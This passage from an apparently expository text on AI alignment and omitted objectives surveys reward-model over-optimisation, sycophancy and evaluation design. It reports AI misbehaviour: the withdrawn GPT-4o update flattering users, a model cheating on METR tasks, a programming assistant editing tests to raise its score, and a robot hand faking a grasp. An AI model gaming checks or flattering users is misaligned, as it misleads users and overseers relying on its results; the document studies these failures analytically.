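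The best policy under a drift penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Weakening the penalty in the example gives these results:

| Penalty strength (λ) | Drift | Average training reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
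| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mainly replaces answer 2 with answer 1, which raises both the training reward and true acceptability. Once answer 2 has almost gone, training can raise the reward further only by replacing answer 1 with answer 3. The training reward then keeps rising, but true acceptability falls, and drops below its starting level when λ is less than about 0.008.

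If α were 1, the reward would match true acceptability exactly, and weakening the penalty would only help. Gans proves that training on such a reward never lowers the expected value of the answers, provided the adopter always values a more acceptable answer at least as much as a less acceptable one. The example proves that harm is possible, but it doesn't show how often real reward models give their highest scores to bad answers.

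### Measuring the rise and fall

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true value of many thousands of answers, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy and measured how the gold model's scores changed.

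They optimised using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This doesn't retrain the model, but it changes which answers come out. The resulting drift is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 3.6 for the best of 100.

With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the drift, the gold reward followed these curves:

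best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The first term describes the early gain and the second the later loss. On the best-of-n curve, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. On the reinforcement learning curve, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

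Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the curve than a close fit to data they had already seen.

Larger proxy reward models lost less of the gold reward at a given drift. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and had less to gain, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same drift.

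The drift penalty worked no better than stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved, but it did not change the gold reward at any given drift. It raised the proxy reward, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning caused much more drift than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a drift limit that is safe for one method may be unsuitable for the other.

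Gao and colleagues considered whether random errors in the proxy could explain the fall in true reward. If the true reward and the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected true reward 1 point above average. Optimisation then raises the true reward half as much as the proxy score, but never lowers it. They therefore expect that most of the fall comes from the proxy failing on unusual answers. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length is no longer better. They compare this with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of an incomplete proxy.

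The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it measures only how far the proxy departs from those labels, not what the labels leave out. If human raters overlook honesty, a reward model trained on their choices can match those choices perfectly and still omit honesty. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second source of over-optimisation, and cite an earlier case in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Total over-optimisation in a real system could therefore be worse than their curves suggest.

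### Later measurements

Some newer methods adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits them when GPT-4's judgements stand in for the true reward. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between drift and quality, but over-optimisation continued and may have got worse.

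Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed drift and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then the gain in true reward is at most

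σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit, K, applies because finding an exceptionally good answer means moving towards answers that the starting model rarely gives. The second limit applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest.

If a developer has 100,000 comparisons and 1 per cent of answers are relevant to a typical prompt, the data can support a gain of at most 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that maximum by only 14 per cent, to 4.5σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the drift limit grow with ln(pM). A tighter limit gives up some of the gain the data can support, while a looser one risks over-optimisation.

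To test the dependence on data, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach when choosing from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln(M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for the square root of M and 57.1 per cent for M.

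The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for a logarithm. For the smallest proxy, ln(M) without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, ln(M) fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better. With or without the square root, the benefit of extra comparisons shrinks quickly.

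Like the 2022 study, this one used a model in place of human judges. It selected answers from a fixed pool or reweighted them to imitate training with a drift penalty, but didn't train any language models against the proxies. Its recommendation about drift limits therefore still needs a test with human preferences and real training, as Aouad and colleagues say. More comparisons of the same kind will not recover a payoff that the people making them overlook.

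### When the drift penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, shows that a penalty on drift can also fail because of how common very large reward errors are, which has little to do with the penalty's strength. An error distribution is light-tailed if the chance of an error larger than t falls at least exponentially as t grows, as it does for the normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if the chance falls more slowly, so that enormous errors are still rare, but less so.

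Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². The starting model then gives answers with an error above a million once in a trillion attempts. Suppose the trained model gives them once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least 1,000, but the drift is only about 0.001 × ln(0.001 × 10¹²), or 0.02, because 99.9 per cent of answers haven't changed. Larger errors allow a bigger gain with less drift, so no fixed penalty strength prevents this. The model's average reward can rise without limit while its answers are, on average, no better than before training.

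The same strategy isn't worthwhile when errors are normally distributed. The probability that the starting model's answer has an error of t or more is roughly e^(−t²/2), so making such answers common requires drift proportional to t², while the reward rises only in proportion to t.

The penalty is enough if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true value. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/λ), which is e^(value/λ) times e^(error/λ). With independent errors, the second factor has the same average at every level of true value and cancels out. Weakening the penalty then always shifts the model towards better answers. With heavy tails, the average of e^(error/λ) is infinite, so this reasoning does not apply.

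Light tails alone do not keep true acceptability from falling. In Gans's example, every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no error can be large, but true acceptability still falls because the worst answer has the largest spurious score. A payoff omitted from the comparisons can easily produce this pattern. If raters overlook accuracy, the answers they overrate most may be the ones that sound best and are least accurate.

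Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails, so their heavy-tailed case is more a warning about future reward sources than an explanation of the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Real scores also have an upper limit, so the gains in the proof can't continue forever. A developer still has reason to check how high very rare answers can score.

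### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. The updated model showed what researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive plans.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI judged that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

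Adding a signal to the reward can make a model favour flattery over honesty, even if nothing is removed. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.8. If the total reward is the main signal plus w times the user rating, the flattering answer wins whenever w is above 0.5. Honesty still counts towards the reward, but with too little weight. Cross and colleagues' badly weighted proxies fail in the same way.

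Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. The trial was very unlikely to expose the model's sycophancy, because it relied on whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases was specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

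This was mainly an omitted payoff. The ratings were a reasonable record of whether people liked an answer at the time, but OpenAI also wanted the model to be honest and good for its users in the longer run. The scoring was also partly at fault if OpenAI meant a thumbs-up to show that an answer had helped, because a user who feels flattered may give one to useless advice. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the other changes, so we can't tell from it whether the ratings alone would have caused the problem.

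### How METR scored a model that cheated

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gives time horizons of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figure depends on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated by getting credit in a way the task did not allow.

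How an evaluator scores cheating can greatly affect a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 50 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30 per cent, so the horizon is below 50 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is above 50 hours. If the evaluator drops the four attempts, the rate is three out of six and the horizon is exactly 50 hours. Dropping them can also bias the estimate, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it couldn't have solved.

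Most cheating of this kind exploits a flaw in scoring, as the programming assistant did when it edited the tests to raise its score. The GPT-4o ratings were different, because users liked the answers they rated highly. But some cheating also involves an omitted payoff. For example, an agent might produce a correct result by using a file it had no permission to open. The score then reflects the correct result but leaves out the adopter's wish that the agent respect limits on how it works.

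METR's three figures measure how the finished model behaved in tests, so they don't show why it cheated. Training on automatic checks could encourage cheating, because an attempt that passes by cheating earns the same reward as an honest one. The figures do show that an adopter can't interpret a test score without knowing what counted as a pass. An employer who would reject work done by forbidden means should count such attempts as failures, which makes the lowest figure the most relevant to that employer.

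### What people expect a model to choose

An adopter could avoid some of this harm by giving a model only the decisions on which its choices would match the adopter's aims. To do that, the adopter has to predict those choices fairly accurately. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested whether people can. In January 2025, they asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions involving tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when acting for a human user in the same situations. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of the right answer. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o that predated the withdrawn update.

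| Decision | People's own average choice | Their average prediction | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
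| Smallest payment in 60 days that would beat 150 tokens in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In each of the nine decisions, participants' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was only 8 to 20 per cent of the way from the human average to GPT-4o's actual average. For example, when dividing 100 tokens with a stranger, GPT-4o gave about 22 more than people did, but participants expected it to give only about 4 more.

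Participants also expected GPT-4o to resemble them personally. Although everyone was predicting the same number, people who gave away more tokens predicted more generous choices. For each extra token a participant gave out of 100, the prediction rose by about 0.35. Participants' generosity also predicted what they expected in a version of the task they hadn't seen before, so they weren't simply repeating their earlier answers. In a second experiment, 300 other people predicted human choices instead. They projected their own choices onto others to a similar extent, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

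GPT-4o can differ from the average person and still serve the user well. In the prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate earned 10 more tokens whatever the other player did, so a user who cared only about tokens would prefer GPT-4o's choice. The same user would not want it to give away half her money. The instructions didn't describe the user's tastes, so the request itself left out part of what GPT-4o missed. The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from training on approval.

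He and colleagues use a simple model to study how these mistakes affect delegation. Suppose a user would lose 4 by acting on her usual guess, and more than 4 by investigating the decision properly. If she delegates, her loss is the square of the distance between the AI's choice and the best one for her. The AI misses by 4.2, so delegating would lose her 17.6. She recognises only half of the miss, so she expects to lose 4.4 and acts on her guess instead. The developer then improves the AI so that it misses by 3.8. She now expects to lose 3.6, so she delegates, and actually loses 14.4. The improvement leaves her worse off because it persuades her to delegate while the AI's choice is still worse for her than her usual guess.

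Projecting one's own tastes onto the AI has a similar effect. Suppose an AI suits the average user perfectly, and each user expects it to move 40 per cent of the way from the average taste to their own. A user whose best choice is 3 units from the average expects to lose 3.2 by delegating, so she delegates, but actually loses 9. A user 4 units away expects to lose 5.8, so she relies on her own guess and loses 4. In this model, people with moderately unusual tastes can do worse than people with very unusual ones.

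The figures for GPT-4o are now old, and He and colleagues expect that newer models may behave more as people predict. They think people's habit of projecting their own tastes onto the model is more likely to last, since people with different tastes will still be predicting the same model's choices. In their data, participants who used AI at least two days a week predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than those who used it less. An adopter deciding what to delegate would therefore do better to run the model on a sample of past decisions and compare its choices with the ones they wanted.

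## Ways to restore missing payoffs, and where they fail

Comparing a system's choices with past decisions can show an adopter that the system leaves something out. The adopter still has to work out what is missing, decide how much it matters and make the system account for it.

### Labels and weights

An adopter can begin by listing every result of the decision that it cares about. Ludwig and Mullainathan want developers to check an algorithm against all of these outcomes, and say that this is not yet standard practice in criminal justice. Making the list can also help a developer notice that they are predicting the wrong thing. For example, agencies often use offenders' predicted risk of crime to decide who gets a place on a social programme, but they need to know how much the programme would help each person.

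The developer then needs a label for each item on the list, and some labels are less biased than others. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest predicting serious offences instead of minor ones, where police have more discretion over whom to arrest, or convictions instead of arrests. But a label that counts only serious offences leaves out the minor ones, which the court may also want to prevent. And by the figures they cite, 90 to 95 per cent of convictions come from plea bargains, so a conviction partly reflects how the lawyers negotiated.

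A developer with several predictions can combine them in a weighted sum, as the repaired care score did with cost and health. Few adopters have stated such weights, but they may be able to say whether a weight is above or below some threshold. Suppose two release tools free the same number of people. One leads to 100 missed court dates and 12 violent crimes, and the other to 130 missed dates and 9 violent crimes. The second tool is better if a violent crime is more than ten times as bad as a missed court date. A judge who could never give an exact weight for violent crime might easily say whether it is more than ten.

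This gets harder as the list grows, because no single threshold is enough when there are three or more outcomes. The developer could instead estimate the weights from past decisions, but only by assuming that those decisions reflected the adopter's aims and not its mistakes. Rambachan needed his exclusion restriction to tell the two apart.

Once the adopter has weights, the developer has to decide whether to use them in training the model or in making decisions from its predictions. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, study a planner who chooses people for a limited number of places, such as jobs, and gives extra weight to the results of a disadvantaged group. They prove that the planner should train the model to predict everyone's results as accurately as possible, using all the available data, and apply the weights only afterwards,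 by setting a different cut-off for each group. If the planner values the disadvantaged group's results at 1.25 times the other group's, and admits members of the other group whose predicted result is at least 10, the cut-off for the disadvantaged group should be 8.

The result holds even when the label is biased, as long as the planner uses her beliefs about how the label relates to the true outcome to correct the predictions. In the earlier example of two policing districts, telling the model which district people lived in made its ranking of offenders worse. If the planner knew that police arrested half of offenders in one district and a tenth in the other, she could divide each person's predicted chance of arrest by the share for their district to get their true chance of offending. Knowing the district would then help her. But if she wrongly believed that police arrested the same share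 of offenders in both districts, knowing the district would mislead her as before. The law may also stop her from using group membership.

### Limits in place of prices

Some adopters will refuse to say how many missed court dates are worth one person's freedom. They can instead limit one outcome and have the system optimise the others, as the bail study did with the racial make-up of the jail population.

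New York City did something similar with the release tool it introduced in November 2019, which Ludwig and Mullainathan's team helped to build. The city set the cut-offs using estimates of how far the release rate could rise without increasing missed court dates. The old tool had recommended release for 32 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants, while the new one recommended it for 83.9 and 83.5 per cent. But judges still made the decisions, and despite the nearly equal recommendations, their decisions produced a gap of 3 percentage points in favour of white defendants. An adopter that wants to limit an outcome therefore has to check the final decisions as well as the system's advice.

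A city that limits missed court dates still weighs them against releases, if only implicitly. If allowing one more missed date would let it release 20 more people, a city that keeps to its limit acts as if one missed date outweighs 20 releases. This implied trade-off can also change from year to year without anyone noticing, because it depends on who comes before the court.

Two reasonable limits may also be impossible to meet together. Suppose a tool sorts defendants into a high-risk band, in which 60 per cent would miss court, and a low-risk band, in which 10 per cent would. These rates are the same in groups A and B, which have 100 people each, so each band means the same risk in either group. But 40 people in group A would miss court, compared with 20 in group B.

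| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the high-risk band | 60 | 20 |
| People in that band who would attend court | 24 | 8 |
| All people who would attend court | 60 | 80 |
| Share of those attending whom the tool wrongly rates as high risk | 40% | 10% |

An adopter might want the scores to mean the same thing in both groups and the tool to make this error equally often in both. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that no prediction method can do both when the groups' underlying rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly. Rambachan and colleagues take such conflicts as a reason to define fairness by the results of decisions instead of by properties of the predictions. The adopter then has to say which results it wants, and so faces the problem of weights again.

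### When weights in training make the model worse

Many developers weight errors in training by how much they matter to the adopter. For example, they might give missed pneumonia more weight than a false alarm, because a missed case may let the patient die while a false alarm inconveniences them. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Misaligned by Design* and found that it can backfire, even when the weights are exactly what the adopter wants.

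An image classifier learns by reducing its loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to the correct answer. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer can multiply the penalty on pneumonia images by 99. Alternatively, she can train with the ordinary penalty and adjust the model's probabilities afterwards. Suppose the model gives an X-ray a 2 per cent chance of showing pneumonia, 50 per cent of showing another condition and 48 per cent of showing nothing wrong. Multiplying the pneumonia figure by 99 and rescaling all three to add up to 100 per cent gives 67, 17 and 16 per cent, so the system reports pneumonia.

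Autor and colleagues compared the two methods on 91,324 single-label images from a public collection of chest X-rays and on two standard sets of everyday pictures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a 121-layer neural network on the X-rays and adapted an existing image model with 86 million parameters to the pictures. In most tests, they gave one class 99 times the weight of each of the others. In one, they weighted each X-ray class by its rarity. They trained each version five times and scored both methods on the weighted loss, which weighted training is designed to reduce.

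| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in value of final classifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
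| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in every case, and in all but infiltration its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The last column matters more to an adopter because it measures the system's final classifications, giving more weight to correct answers on the emphasised class. These gains are smaller than the reductions in loss in every test except the one weighted by rarity, because a better probability often leads to the same classification. For cats, a 27 per cent reduction in loss improved the final classifications by only 0.1 per cent.

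The weights still have to go somewhere. On pneumonia, a model trained without weights did worse than weighted training if nobody adjusted its predictions.

Autor and colleagues explain the results by separating two things that the loss rewards: learning how likely each answer is and choosing what to report. Weighting corrects the choice but can reduce the reward for learning. Suppose a model has learned only that each patient in a group has a 50 per cent chance of pneumonia. With weights of 99 to 1, it minimises its loss by reporting 99 per cent for all of them. If it then learns to separate patients with a 20 per cent chance from those with an 80 per cent chance, its best reports are about 96 and 99.7 per cent. Because the reports barely change, the weighted loss falls by only about 15 per cent, compared with about 28 per cent for the ordinary loss. In the extreme case, where all the weight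 is on pneumonia, the model can minimise the loss by reporting 100 per cent for everybody, without learning anything.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The weaker reward is in one sense correct, because a doctor who accepts the 99-to-1 weighting would treat both sets of patients as possible pneumonia cases. If training always found the model with the lowest weighted loss, no other method could beat it on that measure. The argument therefore depends on training being imperfect. Training improves a model in small steps, and a flatter objective gives those steps less guidance. The experiments show that weighted training did worse, but not that the flatter objective was the reason.

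Another possibility is that heavy weights make the model depend too much on a few images, since only about three in every thousand training X-rays showed pneumonia. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because, if it were right, unweighted training would give better results even without the adjustment. Their argument doesn't rule out noise from a few heavily weighted images, because the unadjusted model was trained for a different objective. But rarity can't fully explain the result, since cats make up a tenth of the pictures in CIFAR-10.

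The finding covers a fairly narrow set of tasks. The systems sorted images into several classes. Three of the same researchers had earlier found only small effects on a yes-or-no pneumonia test. Their theory also implies that weighting strengthens the reward for learning when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, so weighted training might do better where the task is easy to learn. They did not study systems that make a series of decisions or are given new kinds of data after training. A language model that writes an essay doesn't produce a short list of probabilities that a developer could reweight.

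Where the method applies, an adopter that changes its mind about the weights can adjust the old predictions without training a new model. An adopter whose model already has weights built in can reverse the formula to recover ordinary probabilities, but not anything the model failed to learn. Neither method helps with a payoff that nobody has identified.

### Treating the objective as evidence

Inverse reward design tries to deal with payoffs that the designer never thought of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed it in 2017. The agent doesn't take its reward function literally. It treats the function as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. By Bayes' rule,

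P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward, training setting) × P(true reward)

The first factor on the right is the chance that a designer with a particular true reward would have written this stated reward. The method assumes she tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training setting.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to cross some terrain to reach a target. The designer expects only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours dirt paths and doesn't mention lava. If the robot later meets lava and takes the reward literally, it will walk across it. Under inverse reward design, the robot reasons that the designer would have written the same reward whether she thought lava was harmless or disastrous, because lava made no difference in training. It therefore infers nothing about lava from the omission, but still treats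 her preference for dirt over grass as evidence.

The robot also has to be cautious. Suppose the route across the lava takes 4 steps and the route around it takes 10, each step loses 1 point of reward, and the robot assigns a 10 per cent chance to lava doing damage worth 50 points. Crossing loses 9 points on average and going around loses 10, so a robot that maximises expected reward will still cross, while one that plans for the worst plausible reward will go around.

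The same caution might make the robot refuse to cross a harmless blue carpet. Caution also fails if the robot can't recognise that it has met something new. If its camera can't tell lava from dirt, the robot will cross lava as it would dirt.

The assumption about the designer creates a further problem. If the training setting had contained lava and she had forgotten to penalise it, the robot would infer that she didn't mind lava. A bail algorithm is in this position, since violent defendants appear throughout its training data. If its developer has it predict only missed court dates, an algorithm using inverse reward design would infer that she doesn't care about violence. The method is therefore better suited to payoffs that didn't matter during training than to those the designer overlooked there. The terrain example is also a small grid with a few types of ground, far simpler than the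 settings where most of the omissions in courts, hospitals and feeds arose.

### Limiting side effects and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies for over-optimisation in their model. They assume that true utility is concave and the cost in resources is convex, which means roughly that each extra unit of anything adds no more benefit than the one before and uses at least as many resources.

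One remedy is to make the agent leave every attribute that the proxy omits unchanged. If the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes, any rise in the proxy is then an equal rise in true utility. In the school example, a program that could not change the time spent on writing would use spare hours for arithmetic and then stop. But if the timetable had no spare hours, the program could do nothing, even if there were two hours of arithmetic and eight of writing, and moving some time from writing to arithmetic would help.

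The larger difficulty is that the agent must hold steady many things that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by penalising change in general. One proposal that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had never existed, and penalises large differences. They expect this to remain hard to do reliably. The drift penalty for language models is loosely similar, but it limits changes in the model's answers rather than the changes those answers cause in the world.

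The other remedy is to let the adopter review the results at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the agent off. This alone guarantees nothing, because before the first review the agent could destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits just to raise the proxy slightly. In the worst case, the adopter's best option is to switch the agent off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the agent is efficient, so it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in the proxy. The adopter should then put into the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every increase in such a proxy raises true utility, as long as the agent stays close enough to the starting point. The adopter can choose the attributes again after each review.

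The agent must not make too large a change between reviews. If the school's program moves one hour from writing to arithmetic between reviews, the school can stop it at the best timetable, five hours of each. If it moves seven hours before the first review, it reaches nine hours of arithmetic and one of writing, which is worse for the school than the timetable it started with.

This guarantee can also stop applying before the school reaches the best timetable. Suppose the school has 20 hours, currently divided into 4 each of arithmetic, writing and art and 8 of music. It values all four subjects in the same way, and its proxy can name only two. If it names arithmetic and writing, the program might take an hour from music, which would help, or from art, which would do harm. The school can't tell in advance which subject will lose the hour. The best timetable has 5 hours of each subject, but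 the school has no safe way to get there.

Combining the remedies solves this. At each review, the adopter names one attribute with the highest sensitivity and one with the lowest, and prevents the agent from changing the others. The school could first name arithmetic and music, which would move to 6 hours each while writing and art stayed at 4. Naming writing and arithmetic next would bring both to 5, and then naming art and music would bring those to 5 as well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process reaches the best possible outcome.

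The proof assumes that the adopter knows the sensitivity of every attribute at each review, including those outside the current proxy. The method therefore helps an adopter that knows what it wants but can't express it all in one objective, though not one that has overlooked something. The proof also assumes that the agent never interferes with the reviews. Reviews work best for harm that shows quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within three days, but Facebook's removal of quality terms looked good after a month and bad only after two years.

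### Letting a person overrule the system

An adopter can also leave some payoffs out of the system and have a person account for them. The person then has to know when to overrule the system, which Ludwig and Mullainathan call the override problem.

They describe the algorithm as having a "longer" dataset, with far more past cases than any judge could remember, while the judge has a "wider" one that includes what she sees in the courtroom. If she uses her extra information well, she will overrule the algorithm in cases where it would have recommended the same decision as hers if it had that information. If she misreads the information, she will overrule the algorithm even where its recommendation would have differed from her decision with the same information. Angelova and colleagues found judges of both kinds, so getting people to follow the algorithm more often would prevent some mistakes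 and cause others.

An omitted payoff makes good overrides harder to recognise. If a judge releases a disabled child's only carer despite a 40 per cent risk that the carer will miss court, an evaluator who checks only whether overrides improve predictions will count the release as a failure.

Changing what the system shows people can help. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that a specific prediction may serve a judge better than a bare recommendation, which can mislead her if many other things matter to the decision. "Forty per cent risk of missing court" leaves her more room to consider the child than "detain" does. Explanations are less dependable. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite an experiment in which people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier as readily for an empty reason ("because I need to make copies") as for a real one. A judge might accept an algorithm's explanation just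 as easily.

They find more progress in medicine. One team built a system to help radiologists detect breast cancer and displayed its results in a form doctors already knew, and diagnosis improved. Another tested several ways of presenting an algorithm's output and found a combination of doctor and algorithm that did better than either alone. But doctors and developers mostly agree on what counts as a correct diagnosis, so these successes are better evidence about combining information than about restoring a missing aim.

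### When a better forecast leads to worse decisions

The person who supplies the missing information may also have different aims from the organisation. Ruqing Xu (2024) models this in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, using child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as an example. An algorithm scores reports of mistreatment. The agency automatically takes up cases above certain scores and leaves the rest to a social worker, who can see things the algorithm can't but may investigate too rarely because investigating takes effort.

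Suppose the agency loses 7 units of payoff when it fails to investigate a real case and 3 when it investigates a false one. The agency then wants to investigate whenever the chance of mistreatment is above 30 per cent, but the social worker investigates only from 50 per cent upwards, so they disagree about the cases in between.

Suppose the algorithm puts a case at 40 per cent. If the social worker's own information will move this to either 10 or 70 per cent, he will do what the agency would have done, so the agency should let him decide. If it will move the figure only to 35 or 60 per cent, he will drop the case at 35 per cent against the agency's wishes, so the agency does better to order an investigation itself. Ruqing Xu proves that, in general, handing over the decision is strictly better only when the person's information can lead to either action and the organisation would agree with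 the choice each time.

An agency that has to leave the decision to the social worker can therefore be worse off when he is somewhat better informed. At 60 per cent, a social worker who knows nothing more than the algorithm will investigate, as the agency wants. If he has information that moves the figure to 45 or 75 per cent, he will wrongly drop the half of these cases that fall to 45. The agency would gain if his information were strong enough to move the figure to 20 or 100 per cent. An agency that can order the investigation itself never loses when he learns more.

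A better algorithm, by contrast, can do harm even when the agency can choose, after each forecast, whether to decide the case itself. Suppose 40 per cent of reports are real, and the social worker sees a worrying sign in 80 per cent of real cases and 20 per cent of false ones. The best available algorithm sorts reports into two equal groups, one with a 15 per cent chance of mistreatment and the other with a 65 per cent chance.

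| What the social worker sees | Average cost per report to the agency |
|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.92 |
| The most informative algorithm (15% or 65%) | 1.05 |
| A less informative algorithm (20% or 65%) | 0.89 |

The most informative algorithm does worst because of its low forecast. After a forecast of 15 per cent, even a worrying sign raises the social worker's estimate to only 41 per cent, so he drops the case whatever he observes, although the agency would want him to investigate at 41 per cent. After a forecast of 20 per cent, a worrying sign raises his estimate to 50 per cent, which is just enough for him to investigate. The best algorithm in this example therefore mixes some riskier cases into the low group and keeps the high forecast as informative as possible. If the agency could get almost certain forecasts, it would want the most informative ones, because people with different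 cut-offs agree about extreme cases.

Ruqing Xu concludes that rules requiring a "human in the loop" or the most accurate possible algorithm can make some decisions worse. Xu interprets the European Union's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems as an obligation to leave every decision to a person, but the wording quoted in the paper requires only that people be able to oversee the system effectively.

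The model assumes that the agency knows the social worker's cut-off and how good his information is, and that he combines that information with the forecast using Bayes' rule. Real people may not consistently apply a cut-off or follow Bayes' rule. As Ruqing Xu acknowledges, they may also stop trusting an algorithm if they discover that it withholds information.

A more basic assumption is that the agency's payoffs are the right ones. The social worker may set his cut-off at 50 per cent because he has seen needless investigations harm families in ways that the agency's figure of 3 leaves out. His supposed bias would then reflect the missing payoff, and an algorithm designed to compensate for it would make the omission worse.

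### Who chooses the payoffs

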